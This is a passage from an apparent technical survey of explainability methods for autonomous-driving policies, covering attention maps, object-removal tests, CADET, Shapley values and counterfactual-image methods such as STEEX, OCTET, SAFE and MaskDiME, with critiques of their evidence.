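The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. Lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars are all strong edges, so a method that only traced edges would produce a map that seemed to show the policy using the right parts of the scene. For PilotNet, there is better evidence than the map's appearance. When Bojarski and colleagues shifted only the highlighted pixels, the steering angle changed significantly, and when they shifted all the others, it hardly changed.

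Researchers still use the randomised-network test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the map may still rank the causes wrongly.

A separate objection to attention maps is that inputs with larger attention weights do not always have a larger effect on the output. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, trace this objection to Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*, which demonstrated the problem in work on language. An attention weight measures how much information the network mixes in from one input at one step, but later steps may make little use of that information.

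### Removal as an intervention

Removal tests the dependence directly. Run the policy on the full scene to get the path τ. Then remove one part i, keep everything else the same and run the policy again to get τ₋ᵢ. The reliance on i is

rᵢ = ‖τ − τ₋ᵢ‖.

Since only i has changed, a large rᵢ means that the policy used i in its decision, or at least that it responds to i's absence. Part i may be a patch of pixels, an object in a list or a vector inside the network.

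Kim and Canny used removal to clean up their attention maps. They scattered 500 points over the map, more densely where attention was high, and grouped them into blobs. Then they blacked out one blob at a time in the camera image and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. In the two datasets for which they give figures, 62% and 58% of the blobs had no real effect. Some of these are expected, because an attention network has to attend to a region before it can rule it out. For example, theirs attended to bushes in parts of the image where road signs often stand. The test can remove false causes from an attention map but can't find causes that the map missed.

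*Who Make Drivers Stop?* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2020) looks for the object that makes a driver stop. The network takes about a second of video as input and outputs scores for "go" and "stop". When it predicts "stop", the researchers remove each tracked car or pedestrian in turn and select the one whose removal gives the highest score for "go". To remove an object, they delete it from the list of tracked objects and use partial convolutions, an image-repair technique that computes features from the unmasked pixels only. To prepare the network for these removals, they also delete a random object from training scenes where the human driver kept going and keep the label "go", reasoning that removing an object would not have made the driver stop.

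The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for how well the selected box overlaps the correct one. Li, Chan and Chen adapted both attention methods from earlier work, one of them from Kim and Canny.

| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Highest object attention | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
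| Pixel attention, then masking | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Removal of each object | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

Both removal methods outperformed attention alone, by a wide margin in congestion. But they were scored against annotations of what made the human driver stop, which may differ from what made the network output "stop". If a network relied on a shortcut, a method that correctly identified the shortcut would score lower. *DROID* (2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, redesigned the network, which still learned only from the driver's response.

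Removal is easier with planners that read a list of objects, because deleting an entry leaves no hole in an image. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) introduced *PlanT*, the forerunner of PlanT 2.0, and compared it with PlanCNN, a planner that receives the same objects as an image drawn from above. They ranked vehicles by total attention for PlanT, and for PlanCNN by how far the planned path moved when they erased each vehicle individually. They then had a rule-based expert drive using only the top-ranked vehicle. The expert kept 96.8% of its usual driving score with PlanT's ranking and 82.8% with PlanCNN's, but only 29.1% when given just the nearest vehicle.

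Attention seems to perform best here, but the experiment measures whether the top-ranked vehicle is one the expert needs to avoid. PlanT's own path may have depended on something else.

### Attention checked against removal

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez made the direct comparison on PlanT 2.0, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They deleted each object in turn and measured the change in planned speed, Δv, and the average shift of the planned path, D. They call an object relevant if

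R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, D / 1.5 m) > 1.

The two thresholds are 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m because listing the same objects in a different order already changes the planner's output, and 99% of those changes are smaller than these values. For the attention score, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez added up each object's weights over all layers, as Renz and colleagues had done. They sorted the objects by score and classified everything above the first sharp drop as relevant.

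| Scene | Relevant objects found, if there is one (%) | Relevant objects found, if there are two (%) | Correct when attention selects one object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3 | No such scenes | 27.9 |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5 | 48.6 | 25.1 |
| Single lane, junction | 85.5 | 48.1 | 52.0 |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3 | 47.6 | 50.9 |

The first two columns of figures use the setting that misses the fewest relevant objects, and the last uses the setting that raises the fewest false alarms, so no single setting does this well on both measures. In scenes with two relevant objects, attention finds about half of them. It tends to fall on the vehicle directly ahead, perhaps because the expert that PlanT 2.0 imitates bases its speed on that vehicle. In one junction scene, attention picked out a car ahead that was already leaving the junction and missed another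 crossing the planned path.

Other ways of combining the weights did not solve the problem. Using only the last layer's weights gave the worst results. Attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' weights together to trace information through the network, raised fewer false alarms than the sum but missed more relevant objects. The false-alarm figures depend on a strict threshold for relevance, since an object that slows the car by 1.5 m/s counts as irrelevant. Even so, an attention map alone is weak evidence about which objects affected a path.

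### CADET: which dependencies make physical sense

Removing an object can show that a planner depends on it, but not whether it should. CADET, a method by Guo and colleagues, combines removal with a physical check and works on a trained planner without retraining it. Guo and colleagues test it mainly on SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that represents each detected road user by an internal vector called a query. CADET sets one query to zero, reruns only the planning part and measures the change rᵢ in the planned path. Dividing rᵢ by the largest such change in the scene gives that road user's influence, Iᵢ = rᵢ / maxⱼ rⱼ, which lies between 0 and 1.

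The physical check is a plausibility score, also meant to lie between 0 and 1:

ρᵢ = cᵢ · max(πᵢ, uᵢ) · wᵢ.

Here cᵢ is the detector's confidence that the object exists. The path overlap πᵢ measures how far the object, or its predicted motion, intrudes into the corridor the car is about to drive through. The urgency uᵢ rises as the time to collision gets shorter, and it is zero for objects that are moving away or standing off the path. The weight wᵢ depends on the class of object and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. All of these come from the planner's perception outputs, but the rule that combines them does not depend on the training data. Guo and colleagues consider this independence essential because it isn't always possible to tell a shortcut from a real cause using recordings alone.

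The two scores combine into

PCRᵢ = Iᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ) · (1 + λσᵢ),

where σᵢ measures how much the influence varies between environments such as rain and night, and λ sets its weight. An audit of single frames can't estimate σᵢ, so the last factor is then 1. If ρᵢ is 0.6 or more, CADET sets the whole score to zero, so that it never flags a physically plausible cause. It flags a query if the score exceeds 0.5.

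To test this, Guo and colleagues generated 400 simple scenes and wrote a mock planner with known faults. The planner brakes for real hazards, but also for mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. Mailboxes have an average influence of 0.84 and an average plausibility of 0.06, so their score is 0.84 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.79, well above the threshold. Vehicles in the car's path have a similar influence, 0.76, but their plausibility of 0.78 keeps their score low. Trees score about 0.01 because the planner ignores them.

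| Method | Flagged objects that are shortcuts (precision) | Shortcuts that the method flags (recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physical plausibility alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Variation between environments alone | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Using removal alone also flags the real hazards, and using plausibility alone flags every tree. CADET mostly misses mailboxes near the edge of the lane and shortcuts that the program uses only weakly. The setting is favourable to CADET because the method's designers planted the shortcuts themselves and put most of them off the road, where ρ is low.

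In a test of SparseDrive on 81 frames of real driving and 4,016 queries, removing a physically relevant road user changed the plan by an average of 0.046, as a fraction of the plan's size. Removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. The ratio is 9.5 before rounding, so the planner responds mostly to relevant road users. However, the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame had an average effect of 0.048, about as much as a typical real cause. This compares the largest of several dozen values with an average, so it overstates how common the problem is, but effects this large from objects that can't affect the car still need an explanation.

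CADET can also mask the flagged queries and plan again. In the most extreme of the generated scenes, the mock planner had braked for three objects beside a clear road, and masking them lengthened the planned path from 23.0 to 35.9 m. On SparseDrive, masking raised the average distance from the human path only from 0.89 to 0.96 m, and the collision rate from 0.00% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that open-loop error doesn't measure whether a planner relies on the right things, which fits the earlier finding that ego status dominates this measure on nuScenes. But the results would look the same if the flagged dependencies hardly mattered. Both numbers also got slightly worse, so they give no reason to think that the masked planner drives better. Closed-loop tests could show whether it does, but Guo and colleagues leave them to future work.

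### A stability test that could not fail

Guo and colleagues also wanted to measure whether masking makes a planner less sensitive to irrelevant objects. One test is to delete every query with ρ below 0.2 and measure how far the plan moves, with a score of 1 if it doesn't move. This test can't evaluate a repair that has already masked those same queries, because deleting them again changes nothing. The repair would score exactly 1 even if it had removed nothing harmful, or if ρ were wrong about every object. Masking by ρ alone did score 1.00 on all four versions of the mock planner.

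A better test inserts a new irrelevant object, reruns the whole procedure, including the audit, and compares the plans with and without the object. CADET raised the score on this test from 0.82 to 0.97 while masking 13% of the queries. Masking by ρ alone raised it to 0.99 but masked 67%, so a planner can score as very stable because it no longer receives most of the scene. Real recordings have no labels for which objects are irrelevant, so Guo and colleagues use the flawed test there. The score on that test rose from 0.887 to 0.896, a small gain that they describe as an upper bound.

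### Scenes that could not occur

A policy may react to the damage that removal causes, such as a black patch on the road, instead of to the missing object. Li, Chan and Chen found a subtler case with a group of pedestrians on a crossing. Removing any one of them should not change the decision to stop, because the others are still there, but their network gave every pedestrian a high risk score. They suspected that the partial convolutions also weakened the features of the people next to the gap. When they instead painted each pedestrian out of the image, the scores fell, so the explanation depended on the method of removal.

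One way to rule out damage as the cause, proposed by Hooker and colleagues, is to delete the pixels that a heat map marks as important from all training images, train a new network on what is left and check whether its accuracy drops. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in its accuracy means that those pixels carried useful information. The heat maps in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), which come from masking parts of the image, passed both this test and the one with random weights. But the test uses a different network from the one in the car, which may have used other information.

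Deleting an object from a list avoids damaged pixels but can still produce an incoherent scene. If the first car in a queue is deleted, the cars behind it are standing still for no visible reason. Zablocki and colleagues give the example of switching a light from green to red, after which pedestrians should start to cross and other vehicles should stop. Using generated images can make altered scenes look more natural but doesn't guarantee that they are coherent.

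### Two causes that hide each other

Removing one thing at a time fails when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose a policy approaches a red light with a stationary car in front of it, and that it plans these speeds:

| Scene | Planned speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Red light and stationary car | 0 |
| Stationary car only | 0.5 |
| Red light only | 1 |
| Neither | 10 |

Removing the light changes the plan by 0.5 m/s, removing the car changes it by 1 m/s, and removing both changes it by 10 m/s. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez use a threshold of 2.0 m/s, which would class both the light and the car as irrelevant despite their joint effect. Li, Chan and Chen describe the same situation in their recordings. Annotators marked the car in front as the reason for a stop, but removing that car might not change anything while the light is red.

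The opposite error occurs when two causes have an effect only together. If two slow vehicles block both lanes and hold the car to 4 m/s, removing either one lets it go back to 10 m/s. Each vehicle then seems to account for the full 6 m/s slowdown, so the two estimates add up to twice the real effect.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory that some explanation methods approximate, corrects the totals by averaging each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could appear. The red light lowers the speed by 9 m/s if it comes first and by 0.5 m/s if it comes second, for an average of 4.75. The stationary car's average is (9.5 + 1) / 2 = 5.25, so together they account for the whole 10 m/s. The two slow vehicles average 3 m/s each. But these averages don't show whether either cause would have been enough alone or both were necessary. Finding that out requires looking at the separate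 runs, and their number grows quickly. With 50 objects there are 1,225 pairs and about 10¹⁵ possible sets.

Redundancy may also explain a result from Baidu. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built a planner called DriveInsight and set its inputs to zero one at a time. Driving got much worse without the bird's-eye-view features but hardly changed without the list of obstacles or the stop signs, so they concluded that the obstacle list and stop signs were insignificant for the plan. However, the bird's-eye-view features come from cameras and lidar and probably contain the obstacles too. The researchers also hid some inputs at random during training, which teaches a planner to manage without any one of them. Showing whether the plan depends on the obstacles would require removing them from both the list and the bird's-eye-view features.

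The same problem affects any method that treats the results of single removals as ground truth. When two cars stand one behind the other, removing one at a time may classify both as irrelevant, and attention to either then counts as a false alarm. The precision of attention may therefore be somewhat higher than Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured. Redundancy could cause a different kind of false alarm in CADET. Suppose two pedestrians cross side by side and removing either changes the plan by 0.002, while removing a parked van well off the road changes it by 0.004. The van has the largest effect in the scene, so its influence is 1, and CADET flags it even though a typical real cause has more than ten times the effect. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their audit, which examines one query at a time and can miss a shortcut that depends slightly on each of many queries.

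### Cues that matter indirectly

CADET's physical score depends on whether an object could get in the car's way, but good drivers also respond to objects that can't. A bus at a roadside stop may hide a child about to run out, and a car stopped in the next lane before a crossing may have stopped for someone out of view. Both are outside the corridor, so their plausibility is near zero. If a planner slows down for the bus, CADET could flag the bus as a shortcut, and masking it would remove a sensible precaution.

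Uncertain detections cause a similar error. A car with a detection confidence of 0.3 and a path overlap of 0.6 gets a plausibility of 0.18 if its class weight is 1 and its urgency is no higher than the overlap. CADET would treat the car as physically irrelevant because of the low detection confidence, although slowing down for a partly visible car is often right.

Protecting plausible causes can also hide faults. One example is the policy that ignores the traffic light and brakes when the car ahead brakes. The car ahead is close and in the corridor, so its plausibility is high and CADET never flags it, however much the policy relies on it. Removing that car at a red light would expose the fault, because the policy would drive on.

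## Changing the scene until the decision flips

Removing an object tests only one kind of change, and someone has to choose the object first. With a counterfactual method, the user specifies a different decision, such as driving on instead of stopping, and the method searches for a slightly altered scene in which the policy makes that decision. The differences between this counterfactual scene and the real one serve as the explanation. For example, "the car would have driven on if the light had been green" shows which property of the light mattered, and a heat map can't show that.

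### The objective

The method comes from work on data protection law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) for people affected by automated decisions, such as a refused loan. The applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have been enough, without the bank having to explain how its model works. Wachter and colleagues describe such an explanation as "the smallest change to the world" that produces the desired outcome.

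Let f be the policy, x the real scene and y′ the other decision. The search looks for the scene x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term measures how far the policy is from deciding y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the real scene. The weight λ balances the two. The search raises λ until the decision flips and keeps the closest scene that flips it.

A useful counterfactual must flip the decision, change the scene only slightly, and look realistic. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) calls these requirements validity, proximity and plausibility. The formula covers only the first two, so methods for driving scenes need another way to keep the altered scene realistic, and they differ mainly in how they do this.

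### A policy that runs red lights

Suppose a policy brakes whenever

s = 1.5r − 0.1(g − 25)

is above zero. Here r is 1 for a red light and 0 for a green one, and g is the distance in metres to a stationary car ahead. In the real scene the light is red and the car is 20 m away, so s = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the policy brakes.

| Scene | s | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, car at 20 m (the real scene) | 2 | Brakes |
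| Green light, car at 20 m | 0.5 | Brakes |
| Red light, car at 40 m | 0 | Drives through the red light |
| Green light, car at 25 m | 0 | Drives on |

Moving the car ahead to 40 m flips the decision, but turning the light green alone does not. The policy therefore has a fault, since it runs a red light once the car ahead is far enough away.

The last row also flips the decision, and it looks harmless. An investigator who saw only that counterfactual would conclude that the policy drives on when the light is green and the car ahead has moved up a little, as any good driver would. Both counterfactuals are correct, and which one the search returns depends on how d weighs a change of colour against a change of distance. The policy does not affect that weighting.

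Suppose that changing the light counts the same in d as moving the car 18 m. If d is the sum of the changes, the scene at 40 m has d = 20 and the green-light scene has d = 18 + 5 = 23, so the search returns the scene that reveals the fault. If d is the straight-line distance, the green-light scene has d = √(18² + 5²) = 18.7, so the search returns that harmless scene. Showing several counterfactuals reduces the risk of missing a fault, but a real street scene may have dozens, and someone has to sort through them.

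Realism matters even in this small example. If the search can set r to any value between 0 and 1, the closest scene by straight-line distance has r = 0.45 and the car at 31.8 m. Its distance is only 15.4, but the scene is unrealistic because no traffic light is 45% red.

### Why a search over pixels produces noise

A camera image of 512 × 256 pixels contains 393,216 colour values. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and a policy's braking score changes by 0.001 per unit of change in a typical value. The smallest step an ordinary image file can store is 1/255. Shifting every value by that much, in whichever direction lowers the score, reduces the score by 393,216 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 1.5. That is as much as the red light contributes in the example above, yet nobody could see the change.

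An image altered like this is an adversarial example. The simplest recipe for one is

x′ = x − η · sign(∇ₓL),

where L measures how far the policy is from the other decision and η is the size of the step. The result flips the decision with a tiny change, so it meets the first two demands almost perfectly. It tells an investigator that the network is fragile, but not whether the network stopped for the light or for the car. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. What separates them is whether the changes mean anything to a person.

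The usual remedy is to search over the input z of an image generator G instead of over pixels. G is a network that has learned from real photographs to turn z, a list of numbers, into an image. The search chooses z to minimise the same kind of sum, with G(z) as the altered scene. Since G has learned to draw streets, most changes to z produce a different street rather than invisible noise.

### STEEX: changing how things look

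Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, were the first to make this work for complex street scenes. STEEX proceeds in four steps:

1. A segmentation network labels every pixel of the camera image with one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. This layout stays fixed from then on.
2. An encoder describes the appearance of each class by a vector. All the cars in the picture share one vector, and all the traffic lights share another.
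3. A generator redraws the image from the layout and the vectors.
4. A gradient search adjusts the vectors over 100 steps to make the redrawn image get the other decision, with a penalty for moving away from the original vectors.

STEEX explains a classifier that takes a single image and outputs either "move forward" or "stop or slow down". The classifier was trained on BDD-OIA, a set of about 20,000 street scenes in which people marked the permissible actions. The counterfactuals use scenes from the larger BDD100k dataset. STEEX flipped the decision in more than 99.5% of cases, mostly by changing things that ought to matter, such as the colour of a traffic light or the brake lights of the car in front.

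Several changes often appear together, so it is hard to know which were necessary. In one scene, the light turned green and the brake lights of the car ahead went off. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the user restrict the search to chosen classes. When they allowed only the traffic lights to change, a green light flipped the decision to "move forward", although a stopped car still blocked the way. In other scenes they allowed only the buildings to change, and green or red gleams on the façades flipped the decision to "move forward" or "stop". The classifier had apparently learned to respond to coloured patches wherever they appear. These are individual pictures, and Jacob and colleagues do not report how often such faults occur.

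STEEX also tests whether its edits depend on the model under study, using photographs of faces. Three networks learned to tell young faces from old ones, but one saw only the top third of each image, one only the middle and one only the bottom. Hats and hair changed most in the edits for the top network, noses, glasses and eyes in those for the middle network, and necks, necklaces and clothes in those for the bottom network. This is good evidence that the edits reflect what a network uses, though a driving classifier's flaws can be subtler than ignoring two thirds of the image.

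STEEX's main limitation is that it keeps the layout fixed, so it can repaint a car but can't move it. It would find no counterfactual for the policy in the worked example, because turning the light green leaves s at 0.5 and the fault appears only when the car is farther away.

### OCTET: moving objects

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from several of the same researchers, removes this restriction. It uses a generator that composes each image from 40 "blobs". Each blob has five numbers for its place and shape (two coordinates, size, proportions and rotation) and a vector for its appearance. In a well-trained generator, each blob corresponds to one element of the scene, such as a particular car. The generator learns this division from unlabelled images. A blob disappears if its size falls to zero or below, so the search can also add and remove objects.

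Before the search begins, OCTET has to find blobs that reproduce the real image. An encoder makes a first guess, and an optimisation refines it until the redrawn image matches the original in its pixels, in its general appearance and in the internal features of the model under study. The last condition matters because a redrawn image that already gets a different decision would be useless as a starting point. The search then changes the blobs, with the distance

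d = Σₖ ( |φₖ − φₖ⁰| + |ψₖ − ψₖ⁰| ),

where φₖ is the place and shape of blob k, ψₖ is its appearance, and the superscript 0 marks the values for the real image. Adding absolute differences favours large changes to a few blobs over small changes to all of them, and a person can read a few changes more easily.

Zemni and colleagues used OCTET to explain a classifier trained on BDD-OIA with separate yes-or-no outputs for forward, stop, left and right. In one scene, the classifier judged that the car could go left. OCTET flipped this decision by moving the cars parked on the left closer. When the user restricted the search to one yellow car, moving it to the left was enough, and when only the road could change, OCTET added a double line. In another scene, the classifier did not output "stop" although the car in front seemed to be braking. It would have done so if that car had been closer with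 clearer brake lights or, unexpectedly, if another vehicle's brake lights had been on.

The same search works for a perception network. Zemni and colleagues edited the output of a network that marks drivable lanes, then used OCTET to find an image that would produce the edited output. The network treated a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line.

Zemni and colleagues tested with 40 people whether anyone learns something from such pictures, which success rates and image quality don't show. They deliberately trained a flawed "turn right" classifier, in which a car on the left side of the road could affect the output as well as one on the right. All participants saw a series of images with the classifier's decisions, and half also saw a counterfactual for each image. Everyone then had to predict the classifier's decisions on new images, without counterfactuals,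 and describe in their own words what they had understood.

| Group | Participants | Correct predictions | Mentioned the left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterfactuals | 20 | 70% | 65% |
| Without | 20 | 52.5% | 0% |

The difference in predictions is statistically significant (p = 0.0028). Guessing would give about 50%, so the group without counterfactuals had learned almost nothing from seeing the classifier's decisions. The study counted anyone who used the word "left" as having found the flaw, which is a crude measure. A third of the people with counterfactuals still missed the flaw, though it was visible in the pictures. Because the other group had no explanations, the study can't show whether counterfactuals work better than heat maps.

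### SAFE: editing where the heat map points

With STEEX and OCTET, the user may choose which parts of the scene can change. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object that a smaller change might lie in a part that the user did not choose. Their method takes the choice from the network under study. A Grad-CAM heat map s marks the pixels that supposedly mattered, with values near 1 for important pixels. A generator receives the image, the heat map and the target decision, and draws the counterfactual directly. One term in its training penalises changes outside the marked area:

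L = ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Another term requires that the generator can turn x′ back into x, which discourages needless changes.

The explained model is again a stop-or-go classifier trained on BDD-OIA, here with images of 128 × 256 pixels. SAFE flipped 93.8% of the classifier's decisions, while two ordinary image-translation networks trained for the same task flipped 55.1% and 56.4%. In one example, SAFE changed "stop" to "go" by fading out a pedestrian and a yellow car and turning a street sign into a green traffic light. These are large changes for a method meant to make minimal ones, and the example doesn't show which of the three edits was needed. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues report no user study.

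SAFE's training penalty forces the edits into the area that the Grad-CAM heat map marks. The SAFE paper takes the location of the edits as a sign that the classifier had learned to look at relevant features, but because of the penalty, their location is not independent evidence. If the heat map misses a cue, SAFE will tend to leave that cue unchanged, even if changing it would have been the smallest edit that flips the decision.

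### Diffusion models

Newer methods generate counterfactuals with diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing it gradually. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adds enough noise to the camera image to blur its details but not its structure, then removes the noise in 60 steps. At each step, it estimates what the clean image will look like and runs the classifier on that estimate. It then uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the image so that the other decision becomes more likely. Two further terms in this adjustment keep the result similar to the original image.

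Without a restriction, this process alters the whole picture, so MaskDiME changes only the 10% of pixels with the largest gradients, plus a small margin, and restores the rest from the original image. It recalculates this mask at every step, so the edited area can move as the picture changes. If the decision doesn't flip, the procedure starts again with more weight on the classifier.

MaskDiME flipped every decision of a classifier that chooses between "forward" and "slow down" on both BDD100k and BDD-OIA, often by changing the colour of traffic lights. DiME, the 2022 method it builds on, flipped 90.5% of decisions on BDD100k and 91.7% on BDD-OIA. On photographs of faces, DiME took more than 30 times as long as MaskDiME.

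| Method | Decisions explained | What the method can change | Decisions flipped (%) | FID | Study with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | Forward or stop | Appearance of each class of object | 99.5 | 58.8 | No |
| OCTET | Forward, stop, left, right | Position and appearance of each object | 96.1 | 55.0 | Yes |
| SAFE | Go or stop | Mainly pixels that a heat map marks | 93.8 | 28.5 | No |
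| MaskDiME | Forward or slow down | Pixels with the largest gradients | 100 | 3.2 | No |

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values mean more realistic images. The OCTET figures are the ones Samadi, Shirian and colleagues quote for comparison with SAFE. The fall from 58.8 to 3.2 exaggerates the progress because STEEX and OCTET redraw the entire image, while MaskDiME keeps most of the original photograph's pixels, which are already realistic. Guo, Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The SAFE images are also smaller than the others, and the classifiers differ.

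A more basic problem is that these datasets contain no true counterfactuals to compare with, as Guo, Christensen and colleagues note. A flip rate of 100% shows that the pictures change the decision, which adversarial noise would also do. It doesn't show that the change they make is the one that matters most. The planted flaw in the OCTET study and the partly blind face networks in the STEEX experiments are better tests, because in both the researchers knew what the model relied on.

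Oueslati and colleagues instead build the classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of named concepts that a user can switch on and off. A person can then see which concept changed as well as which pixels. But the method explains the decisions of its built-in classifier, so it can't explain an existing driving policy. The benchmark they name is also a set of faces.

Realism limits all of these methods. A generator draws what was common in its training images, so it may be poor at drawing the rare scenes that expose a shortcut, such as a red light with no queue. A search that favours realistic pictures may then return a more ordinary counterfactual instead.

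### World models and a different "what if"

A driving world model is a network that predicts how a scene will continue, usually as video, given what the camera has recorded so far and what the car does next. Some developers call these models counterfactual simulators. The models could help keep an edited scene coherent as it unfolds.

The counterfactual question these models usually address, though, is what would have happened if the car had acted differently, rather than what would have made it do so. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found that the models have trouble even with that. In one scene, a red car comes out of a side street as the self-driving car approaches. When asked to show the same moments with the self-driving car accelerating, the world model produced a plausible video without the red car.

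The cause is the information the model receives. Let H be the video up to the moment of the changed action, F what the camera recorded afterwards, and w everything about the world that affects the outcome, including the hidden red car. A world model normally averages over p(w | H), the distribution of worlds that fit H. A true counterfactual has to average over p(w | H, F), the distribution of worlds that fit both H and F, because F shows that the red car was there.

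Zhang and colleagues tested two representative world models in the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action and film what happened. The models' predictions did not match the simulator's footage. Results improved substantially when the researchers carried pixels from the original recording over into the new camera view and had the model fill in only what that recording had not shown. An investigator who wants to know whether earlier braking would have prevented a crash should therefore not trust a world model's video unless the model also used the recording of the crash. The test covers about a second after the changed action and assumes that other road users don't react to it.

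### Drivers trained by reinforcement learning

A policy trained by reinforcement learning often decides from several recent frames, so a counterfactual needs several altered frames that fit together. A car can't jump sideways between two of them. The review *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found few methods for such policies. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, avoid searching through images altogether:

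1. A "teacher" policy learns to drive from four successive pictures of the road, drawn from above. It can change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on.
2. A small "student" network learns to imitate the teacher, a process called policy distillation. It receives a list of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of pictures.
3. A gradient search finds the smallest change to the list that flips the student's action, using the objective of Wachter and colleagues.
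4. The simulator turns the altered list back into pictures, and the teacher decides. The counterfactual counts as valid only if the teacher also switches to the new action.

The fourth step is essential because a student that imitates the teacher well may choose its actions for different reasons, and without the check the method would explain the student rather than the teacher. The students earned between 92% and 102% of their teachers' reward on a simulated highway, and between 83% and 99% at a roundabout. The table gives results for teachers trained with three standard algorithms.

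| Teacher's algorithm | Valid counterfactuals, highway (%) | Valid counterfactuals, roundabout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 97.4 | 68.0 |
| DQN | 87.4 | 60.6 |
| PPO | 97.4 | 86.8 |

At the roundabout, up to two in five counterfactuals failed, even though the students drove nearly as well as their teachers. So similar average reward is weak evidence that two policies share a decision boundary.

In a typical highway result, the A2C policy would have moved left instead of speeding up if the car ahead had been closer. An earlier method, which generates pictures directly, placed cars off the road in some of its counterfactuals. Another method flipped 99.8% of the DQN policy's highway decisions, more than distillation did, but it altered 99% of the pixels, while distillation altered less than 2%. Distillation also involves a trade-off between flipping the decision and keeping the change small.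 When Samadi, Koufos and colleagues lowered λ from 0.99 to 0.1 for the PPO policy on the highway, the average change shrank to about a quarter of its previous size, but the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97.4% to 22.3%.

Changing the positions stored in a list rules out half-drawn cars. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues argue that it also guarantees plausible scenes, but the objective allows two cars to occupy the same place. The method also needs a simulator that can redraw the scene from the list, and it can't reveal that the teacher relies on something in the picture that the list omits.

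*D'BEAST* (2026) changes the agent's training instead of the scene. It compares a normally trained driving agent with versions that learned without its logged bad experiences or without the penalties attached to them. All versions start from the same positions and drive in closed loop. When the normal agent reaches its goal and another version fails, the method searches for a small group of bad experiences that explains the difference in their actions. This gives explanations such as "it slowed down here because of these earlier crashes", which are more useful to a developer than to a crash investigator.

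### From a stop-or-go classifier to a planned path

All four image methods explain classifiers that have never been used to drive a car. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) observes that work on explanation concentrates on perception, and these classifiers are closer to perception than their action outputs suggest. The labels in BDD-OIA record which actions a scene allows, so "stop" and "move forward" can both be true of the same image. A counterfactual for the output "left" therefore shows what would make the classifier predict that a left turn is impossible, but not why a planner that could have turned left went straight.

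The same search is harder to apply to a full planner. A path doesn't flip the way a yes-or-no output does, so someone has to define what counts as a different decision. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues suggest requiring that a continuous output change by more than a threshold δ. But when a planner picks one of many proposals and two scores are nearly equal, a trivial change to the scene may make it jump from one path to another. Planners also use several cameras, so an edit has to look right in all of them.

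The most serious gap is that altering only the image can't reveal a planner's reliance on ego status, the car's own motion. For the version of VAD that planned almost as well with blank images, the search would have to change the picture in some drastic or strange way before the path moved, and the resulting counterfactual would still describe the decision in terms of cars and lights. The search would also need to vary the speed input to find an explanation such as "it would have driven on if it had not already been slowing down."

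Gerstenecker and colleagues made counterfactual scenes for a complete planner by hand when they moved the roadworks in PlanT 2.0's object list. Gagvani and colleagues edited camera images to test their planner's internal features. A vision-language model proposed at most one edit per scene, a diffusion model carried it out, and the planner ran again with the same past motion and route instruction. Researchers can also use such paired scenes to check a driving model's stated reasons. But neither group searched for the smallest edit that would change the path, so even where one edit had little effect, another might have flipped the decision.

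In closed-loop driving, a flipped decision may not matter, because a policy that drives on in one altered frame may brake in the next, a tenth of a second later, and stop in almost the same place. *CounterScene* (2026) works with whole scenes that unfold over time. It identifies the one road user whose behaviour keeps a scene safe, such as a driver who gives way at a junction, and uses a diffusion model to change that behaviour just enough to make the scene dangerous, while the other vehicles keep moving realistically. This flips the safety of the scene, not the planner's decision. If the planner then crashes, the test has found a scene it can't handle, but doesn't show whether it failed to notice the other driver, made a wrong prediction or chose a bad path.

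## Comparing the chosen action with the rejected ones

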